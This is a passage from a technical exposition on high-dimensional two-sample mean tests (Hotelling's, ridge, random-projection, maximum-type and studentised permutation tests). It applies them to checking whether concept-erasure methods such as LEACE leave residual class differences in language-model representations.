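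As an extreme example of ω₁ close to 1, take 768 independent normal coordinates, one with a variance of 1,000 and 767 with a variance of 1. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in one of the low-variance coordinates. D is then 1, and a probe that uses this coordinate has an AUROC of 0.76. The squared distance ‖δ‖² is also 1, but √tr(Σ²) is about 1,000, almost all of it from the high-variance coordinate.

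With 1,000 test vectors in two equal classes, Hotelling's test detects the difference about 84% of the time, even though the dimension is more than three quarters of the sample size. A sum-of-squares test with a correct 5% threshold detects it about 6% of the time and would need about 15,000 vectors to reach 80% power. The sum-of-squares test's power depends on which coordinate the difference is in. If the same D of 1 were in the high-variance coordinate, ‖δ‖² would be 1,000 and the test would detect it almost every time. The power of Hotelling's test would not change, because it depends only on D when the dimension and sample size are fixed.

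Concentrated variance also makes the test less sensitive to the eraser's own estimation error. For a strong original signal and a mean projection fitted on n vectors, the residual has an expected squared length of about tr(Σ)/(np(1 − p)). Substituting this into the power formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

(m/n) · √(ν/2).

When m is a tenth of n, this ratio is about 2 for 768 equal variances, so the test rejects more than half the time. In the example with one high-variance coordinate, ν is 3.1 and the ratio is 0.12. Passing the test in such coordinates is therefore little evidence of how well the eraser fitted the low-variance directions.

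### A weighted sum of chi-squares

Concentrated variance also changes the distribution of the statistic when the means are equal. Let ψ₁, …, ψ_d be the eigenvalues of Ψ = Σ₁/m₁ + Σ₀/m₀, the covariance matrix of δ̂. For normal data with equal means,

‖δ̂‖² = ψ₁Z₁² + … + ψ_dZ_d²,

where the Zⱼ are independent standard normal variables. Each Zⱼ² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the sum is a weighted sum of chi-squares. If no weight dominates, the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal. Feng proves that if a few eigenvalues stay large, the standardised statistic instead approaches

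Σⱼ ωⱼ(Zⱼ² − 1)/√2 + √(1 − Σⱼ ωⱼ²) · Z₀,

where Z₀ is another independent standard normal variable and the sums run over the large eigenvalues. Each ωⱼ is that eigenvalue divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. The chi-square terms are skewed to the right, so a threshold from the normal distribution is too low at the usual levels.

Feng also describes the normal-reference tests of Jin-Ting Zhang and co-authors, which keep the squared length (the L2 norm squared) but compare it with a distribution of a more suitable shape. They approximate the weighted sum by aχ² + b, a rescaled and shifted chi-square variable with f degrees of freedom. They choose a, b and f so that the mean, the variance and the third cumulant, which measures skewness, match those of the statistic. For ‖δ̂‖² these are tr(Ψ), 2 tr(Ψ²) and 8 tr(Ψ³), so the solution is

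a = tr(Ψ³)/tr(Ψ²),
f = tr(Ψ²)³/tr(Ψ³)²,
b = tr(Ψ) − tr(Ψ²)²/tr(Ψ³).

Zhang and co-authors developed this three-cumulant version for testing one sample against a fixed mean. For two samples with unequal covariances, they use an F distribution and estimate its degrees of freedom from the data.

In the example with one loud coordinate, fitting the statistic multiplied by m₀m₁/m gives a = 999, f = 1.002 and b = 765. The fitted distribution is almost exactly that of 1,000 · Z² + 767, where 1,000 · Z² is the loud coordinate's chi-square term and 767 is the average contribution of the quiet ones. The table gives the actual false-alarm rates in this example for large samples with known traces. Dempster's approximation matches only the mean and variance.

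| Intended false-alarm rate | Normal approximation | Dempster's approximation | Three-cumulant chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

With the normal approximation, the test is tolerable at the 5% level but rejects about 20 times as often as it should at the 0.1% level, which an analyst might use when testing many layers or concepts. The chi-square approximation corrects the threshold, but the test still has low power in directions with little variance. Shuffling the labels can also provide a threshold, but it is valid only under certain conditions.

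As in Hotelling's test, an analyst can correct for the eraser's estimation error by dividing the statistic (m₀m₁/m) · ‖δ̂‖² by 1 + m/n before comparing it with the weighted sum.

### Raw, standardised and whitened coordinates

In raw coordinates, T estimates the squared length of a logistic probe's first gradient, up to the constant factor (p(1 − p))². This can be a sensible quantity to test if the concern is a probe with a strong penalty on large weights, because such a probe cannot make much use of low-variance directions. However, linear guardedness also covers probes with very large weights.

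Standardising solves the problem in the example above because the loud direction is a single coordinate, and dividing that coordinate by its standard deviation makes all the variances 1. If the loud direction is instead the sum of all 768 coordinates, every coordinate has a variance of 2.3, and any two have a correlation of 0.57. Standardising then divides all of them by the same number, which leaves the test result unchanged.

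Whitening removes correlations as well, so the squared distance between the class means becomes D². The test sample can't supply a usable whitening matrix when m is smaller than d, but the fitting sample often can. With 100,000 fitting vectors in 768 dimensions, the whitened test vectors have variances between about 0.85 and 1.2 in every direction. Chen and Qin's test on these whitened vectors would detect a D of 1 with 80% power from about 400 test vectors, which is too few to compute T².

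Whitening works only if the fitting sample is much larger than the dimension. With 1,000 fitting vectors in 768 dimensions, it would multiply the variance in some directions by about 65, the same noise amplification that weakens Hotelling's test. Tests that use only part of the covariance information suit that case better. After an erasure, whitening has to take place within the retained subspace, as does the calculation of T².

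Jin and colleagues showed that coordinates can strongly affect a procedure based on Euclidean distance. After they deleted ten probe directions in turn from the V-JEPA 2 features, a probe had an AUROC of 0.599. They then applied invertible linear maps that stretched some directions ten times as much as others, standardised the coordinates again, and repeated the deletions. The average AUROC rose to 0.791, even though these maps preserve everything a linear probe can compute from the original features. When they measured distance with the full covariance matrix, without adjusting its eigenvalues, the AUROC was 0.518 with or without such stretching.

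For the same reason, a sum-of-squares test can give different results for erasers that Hotelling's test cannot distinguish. Suppose a representation has two independent coordinates, a and b, each with variance 1, and a third coordinate that equals 3a plus noise and a gender difference. Mean projection replaces the third coordinate with a constant. LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the other two, which is 3a plus a constant. The edited vectors contain the same information, but after LEACE the variance along the direction that carries a is 10 instead of 1.

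If a test sample of 50 women and 50 men comes from a population with a remaining gap of 0.5 in b, Hotelling's test detects the gap close to 60% of the time after either eraser. A sum-of-squares test with the correct threshold detects it about 60% of the time after mean projection but 8% after LEACE, where the tripled copy of a adds noise. An analyst comparing these two rates could easily conclude, wrongly, that LEACE had erased gender more thoroughly. Whitening both sets of vectors with the fitting sample's covariance makes the sum-of-squares results identical for the two erasers.

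## Regularised, projected and maximum-type tests

Hotelling's test uses the full sample covariance, while sum-of-squares tests ignore most or all of it. Several later tests use part of it, and others check only for coordinates with unusually large differences between the class means. The best choice depends mainly on where the remaining difference is likely to be.

### How to weight the directions

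Suppose first that the within-class covariance Σ is known. A test can then use δ̂ᵀWδ̂ with any weighting matrix W. The sum-of-squares test uses the identity matrix and Hotelling's test uses Σ⁻¹. Using Σ⁻² puts even more weight on low-variance directions than Hotelling's test does.

Li, Qiu and Li (2017), in *A Neighborhood-Assisted Hotelling's T² Test for High-Dimensional Means*, compared these weightings for one sample of normal vectors. When the difference is weak and lies in low-variance directions, Σ⁻² has the most power and the identity has the least. The order reverses when a weak difference lies in high-variance directions. For strong differences, Hotelling's weighting is the best of the three.

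Their example has 60 vectors with 200 coordinates. The correlation between coordinates is 0.6 for neighbours and decays with distance, and eight coordinates have a mean of 0.2 instead of zero. When the eight are adjacent, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.58 with the identity, 0.38 with Σ⁻¹ and 0.14 with Σ⁻². When they are scattered at random, the ratios are 0.63, 1.72 and 1.89. Adjacent coordinates tend to rise together, so a joint shift looks like ordinary variation, while a shift in one coordinate but not in its neighbours stands out more.

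We can find the best weighting for an erased representation by treating δ as random, with mean zero and covariance proportional to some matrix B. The signal in δ̂ᵀWδ̂ is then proportional to tr(WB) on average, and the noise to √tr((WΣ)²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their ratio is largest when W is proportional to Σ⁻¹BΣ⁻¹. An eraser's estimation error leaves a residual spread evenly over the retained directions in whitened coordinates, so B is proportional to Σ in raw coordinates and the best W is Σ⁻¹. These are Hotelling's weights, which are hard to estimate with few samples.

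### Adding a ridge penalty

Regularised Hotelling tests add a constant ρ to every eigenvalue of S before inverting it, which Hu and Bai trace to ridge regression. Chen and co-authors introduced the one-sample version in 2011. Li, Aue and colleagues (2016), in *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T² test in high dimension*, extended it to two classes with the statistic

T²(ρ) = (m₀m₁/m) · δ̂ᵀ(S + ρI)⁻¹δ̂.

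A direction with sample variance ℓ gets the weight 1/(ℓ + ρ) instead of 1/ℓ. When d is 90% of the sample size and every true variance is 1, setting ρ = 1 lowers the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest from about 1,400 to less than 5. As ρ grows, the weights approach equality and the test approaches Bai and Saranadasa's sum-of-squares test.

To get a p-value, compute two sums over the eigenvalues ℓⱼ of S:

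A = Σⱼ ℓⱼ/(ℓⱼ + ρ),
B = Σⱼ ρℓⱼ/(ℓⱼ + ρ)².

(B is now a number, not the matrix above.) A is the effective number of parameters in a ridge regression. With c = 1 − A/m, equal class means give T²(ρ) an approximately normal distribution with

mean A/c and variance 2(A/c³ − B/c⁴).

If d is below m and ρ shrinks to zero, A becomes d and B vanishes, which gives the large-sample mean and variance of Hotelling's T². The approximation assumes that d and m are similar in size, that the eigenvalues of Σ stay bounded, that the data have light tails and that the classes share a covariance matrix.

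The penalty recovers most of the power that Hotelling's test loses when the number of dimensions is close to the number of test vectors. With 1,000 test vectors in 990 dimensions, unit variances and a D of 0.5, the ridge test with ρ = 1 has a power of about 37%, compared with 6% for Hotelling's test and 40% for a test that uses the true covariance.

The ridge test also works well in the earlier example of one high-variance coordinate among 768. With ρ = 1, it detects the difference more than 99% of the time, compared with 84% for Hotelling's test and 6% for the sum-of-squares test.

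However, the ridge test loses sensitivity in directions whose variance is far below ρ. In the V-JEPA 2 features, a gap of 0.1 in the direction with the least variance was enough to give a D of 0.94, but with ρ = 1 it would add less than 0.01 to δᵀ(S + ρI)⁻¹δ.

Li, Aue and colleagues choose ρ by maximising the estimated power against an assumed pattern of differences. The criterion is a signal term divided by √(A/c³ − B/c⁴), and the signal term depends on the pattern:

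| Covariance assumed for δ | Signal term |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the identity | Σⱼ 1/(ℓⱼ + ρ) |
| Proportional to Σ | A/c |
| Proportional to Σ² | (tr(S) − ρA/c)/c |

The middle row matches an eraser's estimation error. For normal data, this choice does not bias the test towards rejection, because the criterion uses only S, which is independent of δ̂. If the pattern is unknown, Li, Aue and colleagues combine the tests for several patterns and take the threshold from their joint distribution.

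Erasure needs no special handling in T²(ρ), A or B. The deleted direction has almost no variance and almost no mean difference, so it adds practically nothing to them when ρ is positive. The first signal term in the table must exclude that direction, however. Dividing T²(ρ) by 1 + m/n corrects for the eraser's estimation error, as in Hotelling's test. Like a sum-of-squares test, the ridge test can give different p-values for mean projection and LEACE unless the analyst whitens the vectors first.

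### A ridge test for heavy-tailed data

A few vectors with very large entries can distort both S and the sample means. In *Elliptical Regularized Hotelling Testing for High Dimensional Data*, Feng, Zhou and Wang (2026) replaced the mean with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. They then rescaled every deviation from this point to the same length before computing the covariance matrix. Their test is for one sample, and unlike the two-class ridge test, it allows a few eigenvalues to grow with the dimension.

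They avoided choosing a penalty by running the test at ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0 times the average variance, and combining the p-values with the Cauchy rule. The rule converts each p-value pᵦ to tan(π(1/2 − pᵦ)), averages the results to get C, and reports

p = 1/2 − arctan(C)/π.

For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 become 31.8, 1.4 and 0. Their average is 11.1, which gives a combined p-value of 0.029. Small p-values dominate the average. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how the tests depend on each other. For the ridge tests, Feng and co-authors prove that the rule becomes exact only as the significance level shrinks towards zero, so it is an approximation at the 5% level.

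In their simulations with 100 vectors, 400 dimensions and a correlation of 0.5 between all coordinates, an ordinary ridge test combined in the same way rejected a true null hypothesis 7.1% of the time for normal data. It rejected only 1.2% of the time for data from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which reduces its power. The robust version rejected 6.2% of the time for the normal data and 5.3% for the t data. *Cauchy-Combined Hettmansperger-Randles Location Tests in High Dimensions* (2026) develops a similar test with a different pair of robust estimates.

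An analyst can apply a one-sample test to two classes by pairing women with men at random and testing whether the differences between their vectors centre on zero. If the class distributions differ only by a shift δ, the differences are symmetric around δ, and their spatial median is δ. Otherwise, the spatial median of the differences can be zero even when the class means differ. Linear guardedness depends on the means, so a robust test can then fail to detect that the concept is still linearly predictable from the representation.

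### Random projections

*A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright, 2011) reduces the dimension of the data before applying Hotelling's test.

1. Draw a k-by-d matrix of independent standard normal numbers, without looking at the data.
2. Multiply every test vector by this matrix, which leaves k numbers per vector.
3. Run Hotelling's test on these numbers, with k in place of d.

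For normal data with a common covariance matrix, the p-value is exact for any d, because the projected vectors are normal too. Lopes and co-authors recommend setting k to about m/2. In whitened coordinates, a random k-dimensional subspace keeps about k/d of the squared distance D². Substituting this into Bai and Saranadasa's power formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to √(y(1 − y)), where y = k/m. The ratio is largest at y = 1/2.

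With that choice, and with equal variance in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratio is ½√(m/d) times that of a sum-of-squares test. For 300 prompts, 4,096 dimensions and a D of 2, the power falls from 94% to about 11%. Random projection does much better when a few directions dominate the variance, because the projected Hotelling test can give those directions little weight. In the example with one high-variance coordinate, projecting the 1,000 vectors to 499 dimensions gives a power of about 94%, higher than Hotelling's test has in all 768 dimensions.

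The p-value also depends on the random matrix, so two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions, and an analyst could keep drawing matrices until the test passes. Ouyang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* by drawing 50 matrices and combining their p-values with the Cauchy rule.

They tried the tests on breast-cancer data with 2,905 gene measurements per patient, repeatedly drawing small subsamples from patients with good and poor outcomes. With 20 and 15 patients in the two groups, the single-projection test rejected equal means in 22% of subsamples, the combined test in 55% and Chen and Qin's test in 44%. With 50 and 30 patients, the rates were 62%, 99.6% and 97%. In simulations with equal means, the combined test's false-alarm rate at the 5% level was mostly between 3% and 8%, with 10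 to 100 vectors per class and 100 to 2,000 dimensions.

Ridge and projection tests are designed to use all the correlations between coordinates. Hu, Tong and Genton (2020), in *A Pairwise Hotelling Method for Testing High-Dimensional Mean Vectors*, warn that this can make a test perform worse when samples are few and most of the true correlations are zero. Their test sums a two-dimensional Hotelling statistic for each strongly correlated pair of coordinates and a squared t-statistic for each coordinate without a strongly correlated partner.

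### Learning a direction on half of the data

An analyst can also learn a direction from the data instead of projecting at random. The analyst splits the test sample in two, trains a linear probe on one half, and uses its weights w to compute a score wᵀx for each vector in the other half. A t-test then compares the average scores of women and men. Once w is fixed, each vector contributes a single number, so the dimension of the representation doesn't affect the validity of the t-test. The test should be one-sided, because a probe that has learned a real difference between the classes will give women higher scores on average.

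The sample used to fit the eraser can't provide the direction, because erasure has already made its class means equal. The correction for estimation error also doesn't carry over to this test. Both halves of the test sample contain the same residual, so a probe trained on one half can detect it in the other.

Kim and Ramdas's cross U-statistic is the simplest version of this test. Its weights are the mean difference in the first half, and its reference distribution is normal whatever the ratio of dimension to sample size. In whitened coordinates, the t-statistic averages about

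aD²/√(aD² + d), where a = mp(1 − p)/2.

For weak differences, this signal-to-noise ratio is 1/√2 times that of a sum-of-squares test on the whole sample. With 300 prompts, 4,096 dimensions and a D of 2, the power is about 74%, compared with 94% for Chen and Qin's test. In return, the analyst doesn't have to estimate tr(Σ²) or worry about a few dominant eigenvalues. In small samples the threshold should come from a t distribution. *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* (Wang, 2026) calculates that the normal threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 6.3% when the second half has 20 vectors per class.

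Wang compared several tests on 40 normally distributed vectors per class, each with 300 independent coordinates. One class had four times the variance of the other. Two of the tests used only five specified coordinates. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% level when the means were equal and when D was about 1.8.

| Test | Equal means | Difference in one of the five coordinates | Concentrated difference elsewhere | Difference spread over the other 295 |
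|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Qin | 5.9% | 30% | 31% | 74% |
| Cross U-statistic, t threshold | 4.9% | 19% | 19% | 47% |
| Largest t-statistic, Bonferroni threshold | 4.9% | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| Direction learned within the five | 4.7% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Hotelling's test on the five | 4.6% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The contrast in the first two rows is partly an effect of scale, because the coordinates had different variances and these two tests did not standardise them.

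At a D of about 0.9 in one of the five coordinates, the test along the learned direction had a power of 55%, compared with 83% for Hotelling's test. Splitting the data loses power when a good test on the whole sample is available. Having to find the direction also loses power, even among five candidates. In a related experiment without a single split, Wang's test detected such a difference 73% of the time with a learned direction and 95% of the time with the right coordinate supplied.

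### Looking for a few large coordinates

A maximum-type test computes a t-statistic for each coordinate and keeps the largest in absolute value. With equal class means and weakly dependent coordinates, the largest squared t-statistic minus 2 log d − log log d approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random variables:

P(max t² − 2 log d + log log d ≤ x) ≈ exp(−e^(−x/2)/√π).

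For 768 coordinates, the 5% threshold for |t| is 4.02. With 1,000 test vectors in two equal classes, the maximum test has about 80% power to detect a gap of 0.31 standard deviations in a single neuron. A sum-of-squares test on independent, standardised coordinates would detect the same gap about 15% of the time. If a D of 0.5 is instead spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, the maximum test has about 8% power and the sum-of-squares test about 48%.

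Li, Aue and colleagues find that, when the coordinates are independent, maximum tests do better than sum-type tests if fewer than about √d coordinates are affected, and worse if more are. For 768 neurons √d is about 28, but this result concerns growth rates, so the crossover in a particular case could be some distance from 28.

Cai, Liu and Xia proposed the best-known version of the test in 2014, which first multiplies the vectors by an estimate of Σ⁻¹. Up to a scale factor, this replaces each coordinate with the part that the other coordinates cannot predict, which often makes an isolated shift easier to detect.

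The Gumbel threshold is unreliable in small samples. In a simulation by Ouyang and colleagues with 15 vectors per class and 2,000 dimensions, Cai, Liu and Xia's test rejected equal means 36% of the time at a nominal 5% level. With 100 vectors per class, the rate was 6%. A t-statistic with 28 degrees of freedom exceeds the threshold for 2,000 coordinates about ten times as often as a normal variable does, which is enough to explain the extra rejections.

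A Bonferroni threshold takes the sample size into account. The test rejects when the smallest of the d t-test p-values is below 0.05/d, and it remains valid however the coordinates depend on each other. For 768 coordinates and 1,000 vectors, the largest |t| must exceed 4.01, so the test loses almost no power compared with using the Gumbel threshold.

When many coordinates are strongly correlated, the Bonferroni correction becomes too strict. Ma, Feng and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive L-statistics for high dimensional test problem*, use a bootstrap instead. A two-class version subtracts each class's sample mean from its vectors, multiplies each centred vector by 1 or −1 at random, and recomputes the largest t-statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the maximum gets when the means are equal.

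Maximum tests depend on the choice of coordinates even more than sum-of-squares tests do, because rotating the representation can spread a gap in one neuron over all the coordinates. To look for leaks in individual neurons, an analyst should therefore run the test on the edited vectors r(x), not on their coordinates in an arbitrary basis of the retained subspace, and must leave out any neuron that the eraser has made constant.

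### Combining sums and maxima

Adaptive tests are designed to detect both differences concentrated in a few coordinates and differences spread across many. Ma and colleagues add up the k largest squared t-statistics, which works best when k is close to the number of coordinates that differ. Since that number is usually unknown, they run the test for several values of k and combine the p-values with the Cauchy rule. Earlier adaptive tests add up higher powers of the coordinate gaps, such as the fourth or sixth, to give large gaps more weight. They then take the smallest p-value across the powers and adjust it for having picked the smallest.

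Ouyang and colleagues add a large bonus to their combined projection statistic when any single t-statistic passes a very high threshold. In theory the bonus almost never appears when the means are equal, but with 15 vectors per class and 2,000 dimensions it raised the false-alarm rate from about 5% to about 20%. This increase had nearly disappeared at 100 vectors per class. Another test with such a bonus had a false-alarm rate of 9% to 10% in Wang's simulations with 40 vectors per class and 60 dimensions.

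Adaptation also reduces power somewhat. Wang combined four sum-type tests that covered different coordinates or weighted them differently, and adjusted the threshold for the choice among them. In 300 dimensions, the combined test detected a difference within the five given coordinates 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the sum over those five. It detected a difference spread over the other coordinates 66% of the time, compared with 75% for the sum over all 300.

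### Choosing a test for an erased representation

The table below matches tests to three likely kinds of residual. An analyst should choose a test before seeing any results on the test sample. The boundary of five vectors per dimension is the target given earlier for Hotelling's test. Whitening uses the fitting sample's covariance, as in the previous section.

| Likely residual | At least five test vectors per dimension | Fewer test vectors | Tests likely to miss it |
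|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all directions in whitened coordinates, as estimation error is | Hotelling's test | Chen and Qin's test after whitening; without a large fitting sample, a ridge test tuned for differences proportional to Σ | Maximum-type tests |
| Confined to a few neurons | Largest t-statistic with a Bonferroni threshold | The same test | Sum-of-squares tests |
| In low-variance directions | Hotelling's test | Chen and Qin's test after whitening; without a large fitting sample, a ridge test with a small penalty or 50 combined random projections | Sum-of-squares tests on raw vectors; ridge tests with a large penalty |
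| Unknown | Hotelling's test and the largest t-statistic, combined with the Cauchy rule | A ridge test and the largest t-statistic, combined with the Cauchy rule | Depends on the penalty and the sample size |

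## Getting a valid p-value with unequal covariances and dependent samples

The p-values of Hotelling's test and most of its alternatives assume that the two classes have the same covariance matrix and that the test vectors are independent. Erased representations often violate both assumptions. In several hundred dimensions, even a small violation can raise a test's false positive rate to about 50%.

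### Why erasure leaves unequal covariances

LEACE and mean projection each apply one linear map P to both classes, so the class covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀ become PΣ₁Pᵀ and PΣ₀Pᵀ. With two classes, P removes only one direction, so any difference between Σ₁ and Σ₀ in the remaining directions is still there after erasure. For example, if women's biographies vary more than men's along some direction before erasure, they usually still do afterward.

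*MANCE* follows LEACE with a projection that removes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most. Across 39 combinations of language model and concept, a small neural network trained after LEACE alone predicted the concept 18.6 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority class. Adding the projection reduced this advantage to 8.9 points, so the covariance differences were large enough to help a nonlinear classifier predict the concept.

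Testing for equal means without assuming equal covariances is known as the Behrens–Fisher problem.

### How a pooled covariance distorts the test

The true covariance of the sample mean difference δ̂ is

Σ₁/m₁ + Σ₀/m₀.

Hotelling's test estimates it from the pooled matrix S. In large samples S is close to (m₁Σ₁ + m₀Σ₀)/m, and multiplying by m/(m₀m₁) gives

Σ₁/m₀ + Σ₀/m₁.

The two expressions differ only in that the class sizes are swapped, so they are the same when the classes are equal in size. Otherwise, the test underestimates the noise and rejects too often if the smaller class varies more, and rejects too rarely if the smaller class varies less.

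Suppose that 10% of the vectors have the concept and that their variance is 10% higher than the others' in every direction. The true variance of each coordinate of δ̂ is then proportional to 0.9 · 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.09, while the pooled estimate is proportional to 0.1 · 1.1 + 0.9 = 1.01. This makes T² about 8% too large. An 8% error hardly matters with a single coordinate, but with 766 the standard deviation of T² is only about 5% of its mean. The table gives the false-alarm rates of a nominal 5% test in large samples.

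| Dimensions | Rare class has 10% more variance | Rare class has 10% less variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 14% | 1.1% |
| 766 | 45% | 0.04% |

The last column is more dangerous for a claim of erasure, because a test that almost never rejects equal means also misses real differences. The biographies are safer because the two groups are nearly equal in size, with women making up 46.3% of the subjects. If the women's vectors had 10% more variance than the men's, the false-alarm rate in 766 dimensions would be only about 6.6%.

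An unpooled statistic gives each class its own covariance matrix:

T²ᵤ = δ̂ᵀ(S₁/m₁ + S₀/m₀)⁻¹δ̂.

If the means are equal and both classes are very large, T²ᵤ follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are retained dimensions. This distribution ignores the error in estimating the covariances, so even thousands of vectors per class may not be enough. With 20,000 normally distributed vectors in two equal classes and 766 dimensions, a chi-square threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 20% instead of 5%, even if the covariances are equal. A permutation test can give a better threshold.

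### The permutation test

*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) traces the idea to an experiment that Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A colleague claimed that they could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and presented all eight in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone guessing gets every cup right with probability 1/70.

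For an erased representation, the class labels take the place of the guesses. The eraser stays fixed throughout.

1. Compute the test statistic on the m edited test vectors with their true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the vectors. This keeps the class sizes m₁ and m₀ and leaves every vector intact.
3. Recompute the statistic, including any class means and covariances it uses.
4. Repeat the second and third steps B times, for example with B = 999.
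5. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one, and report p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).

If 30 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, p is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.031. The added 1 counts the true labelling as one of the possible arrangements, which keeps the p-value valid for any number of shuffles B.

If the test vectors are independent and the women's edited vectors have the same distribution as the men's, every assignment of the labels is equally likely. The true labelling is then no more likely than a shuffled one to give a large statistic, so a p-value of 5% or less occurs at most 5% of the time. This holds for any statistic, dimension and sample size, so the same procedure works for a sum-of-squares, ridge or maximum-type test.

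Shuffling labels among whole vectors also preserves the correlations between coordinates. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) compares this approach with theoretical thresholds in simulations with strongly correlated coordinates. Shuffling brought false-alarm rates considerably closer to the intended level in both 200 and 400 dimensions.

### Equal distributions and equal means

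The guarantee covers equal distributions, but linear guardedness requires only equal means. An ordinary permutation test can therefore reject a representation that is perfectly guarded. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, explain why. A shuffled class is a mixture of women and men, so shuffling produces data that look as if both classes came from the same mixed population. If the means are equal, the shuffled mean difference for one coordinate has variance

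σ₁²/m₀ + σ₀²/m₁,

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the class variances. The true variance is σ₁²/m₁ + σ₀²/m₀, so shuffling swaps the class sizes just as pooling does. In large samples, a permutation test based on the ordinary T² therefore has the same false-alarm rates as in the table above, including the 45% in 766 dimensions.

Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate can get arbitrarily close to 100% when the variances differ enough. If the women's true mean is slightly higher than the men's, a two-sided test can then also reject in nearly half of all samples with the men's sample mean higher, so the sign of the difference is unreliable.

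### Studentised permutation tests

Chung and Romano's remedy is to divide the statistic by an estimate of its own standard error before shuffling. For one coordinate, this gives

t = (difference in sample means) / √(S₁²/m₁ + S₀²/m₀),

where S₁² and S₀² are now the two sample variances. Each shuffle recomputes the denominator as well as the numerator. In large samples, t has a standard normal distribution if the means are equal, whatever the class variances. Shuffled data also give a standard normal distribution, so the threshold is correct. If the two distributions happen to be identical, the test is still exact in samples of any size.

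Ritzwoller and colleagues tried both versions on the log earnings of 29,140 men and 21,602 women, after shifting the two groups to have the same mean. The variance was 0.531 for men and 0.392 for women. In repeated samples of 100 people, the test based on the plain difference rejected equal means too often, and did so even more often after they reduced the women's variance to a third of its original value. The studentised test had approximately the right false-alarm rate in both cases.

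For vectors, the corresponding statistic is T²ᵤ, computed within the retained subspace. An analyst can account for the eraser's estimation error by dividing the original T²ᵤ by 1 + m/n and leaving the shuffled values unchanged. This correction is approximate and assumes that the two samples have similar class shares.

Dividing by standard errors is not enough for some statistics. For example, the largest absolute t-statistic over all coordinates also depends on the correlations between coordinates, which can differ between the classes. Fogarty (2021), in *Prepivoted permutation tests*, proposes taking the p-value from any test of equal means that is valid in large samples and using one minus that p-value as the permutation statistic. The resulting permutation test is exact when the two distributions are equal and valid in large samples when only their means are equal. If the p-value comes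 from a bootstrap, the bootstrap must be rerun for every shuffle, which can be slow.

With several classes, such as parts of speech, the analyst can weight each class mean by its precision and measure how far the means spread around their weighted average. Ritzwoller and colleagues give this statistic for a single coordinate and show that a permutation test based on it is valid when the variances are unequal. *General linear hypothesis testing of high-dimensional mean vectors with unequal covariance matrices* (2024) gives a separate test for several classes when there are more dimensions than samples.

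### What changes in high dimension

The theorems about T²ᵤ hold the dimension fixed while both classes grow, so they offer little assurance when the smaller class has fewer vectors than there are dimensions. For example, with 500 women and 9,500 men in 766 dimensions, and unit variance in every direction, the women's deviations from their mean span only 499 dimensions. In the other 267, S₁ contributes nothing, and the estimated variance of δ̂ is about 1/9,500 instead of 1/500 + 1/9,500. That is 20 times too small, so these directions dominate T²ᵤ.

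Shuffled data have the same defect, so the test stays exact if the two classes have the same distribution. If their covariances differ, the theorems no longer guarantee the right false-alarm rate. The smaller class should therefore have several times as many samples as there are dimensions. Otherwise, a sum-of-squares test is safer.

Chen and Qin's statistic T already allows for unequal covariances, but its normal threshold is unreliable when a few directions hold most of the variance. Wang and Xu (2021), in *An approximate randomization test for high-dimensional two-sample Behrens-Fisher problem under arbitrary covariances*, replaced the normal threshold with one based on random signs:

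1. Within each class, divide the vectors into pairs and take half the difference between the two vectors in each pair.
2. Multiply each half-difference by 1 or −1 at random.
3. Compute T from the signed half-differences as if they were the data.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times and compare the results with T from the original vectors, using the same p-value formula as in a permutation test.

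Subtracting two vectors of the same class cancels the class mean, so the half-differences have mean zero even if the classes have different means. Each half-difference has half the covariance of an original vector, and there are half as many of them, so their class averages have the same covariance as the errors in the original class means. The method avoids ordinary shuffling's sensitivity to unequal covariances because it never mixes women's vectors with men's.

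Wang and Xu prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the intended level as both classes grow, for any pair of covariance matrices, provided the vectors' tails are not too heavy. The classes can differ greatly in size. When a few directions dominate, T follows a weighted chi-square distribution, and the threshold adapts to it. The table shows how often four versions of the test rejected equal means at the 5% level in Wang and Xu's simulations with 300 dimensions.

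| Threshold for T | Identity covariance, 8 and 12 vectors | Identity covariance, 32 and 48 | Unequal covariances with dominant directions, 8 and 12 | Unequal covariances with dominant directions, 32 and 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed half-differences | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Normal distribution | 5.4% | 5.7% | 10.1% | 7.5% |
| Bootstrap (resampled vectors) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
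| Bootstrap (random signs on centred vectors) | 1.3% | 4.8% | 8.6% | 5.6% |

The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples vectors with replacement within each class, almost never rejected the null hypothesis when the covariance was the identity. It treats the sample covariances as the true ones, but the sample eigenvalues are much more uneven than the true ones. With 32 vectors in one class and 48 in the other, this makes the estimated variance of T more than five times too large. Multiplying centred vectors by random signs works for tests based on a maximum, but it can also be far too conservative for a sum of squares in small samples.

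### How dependence shrinks the sample

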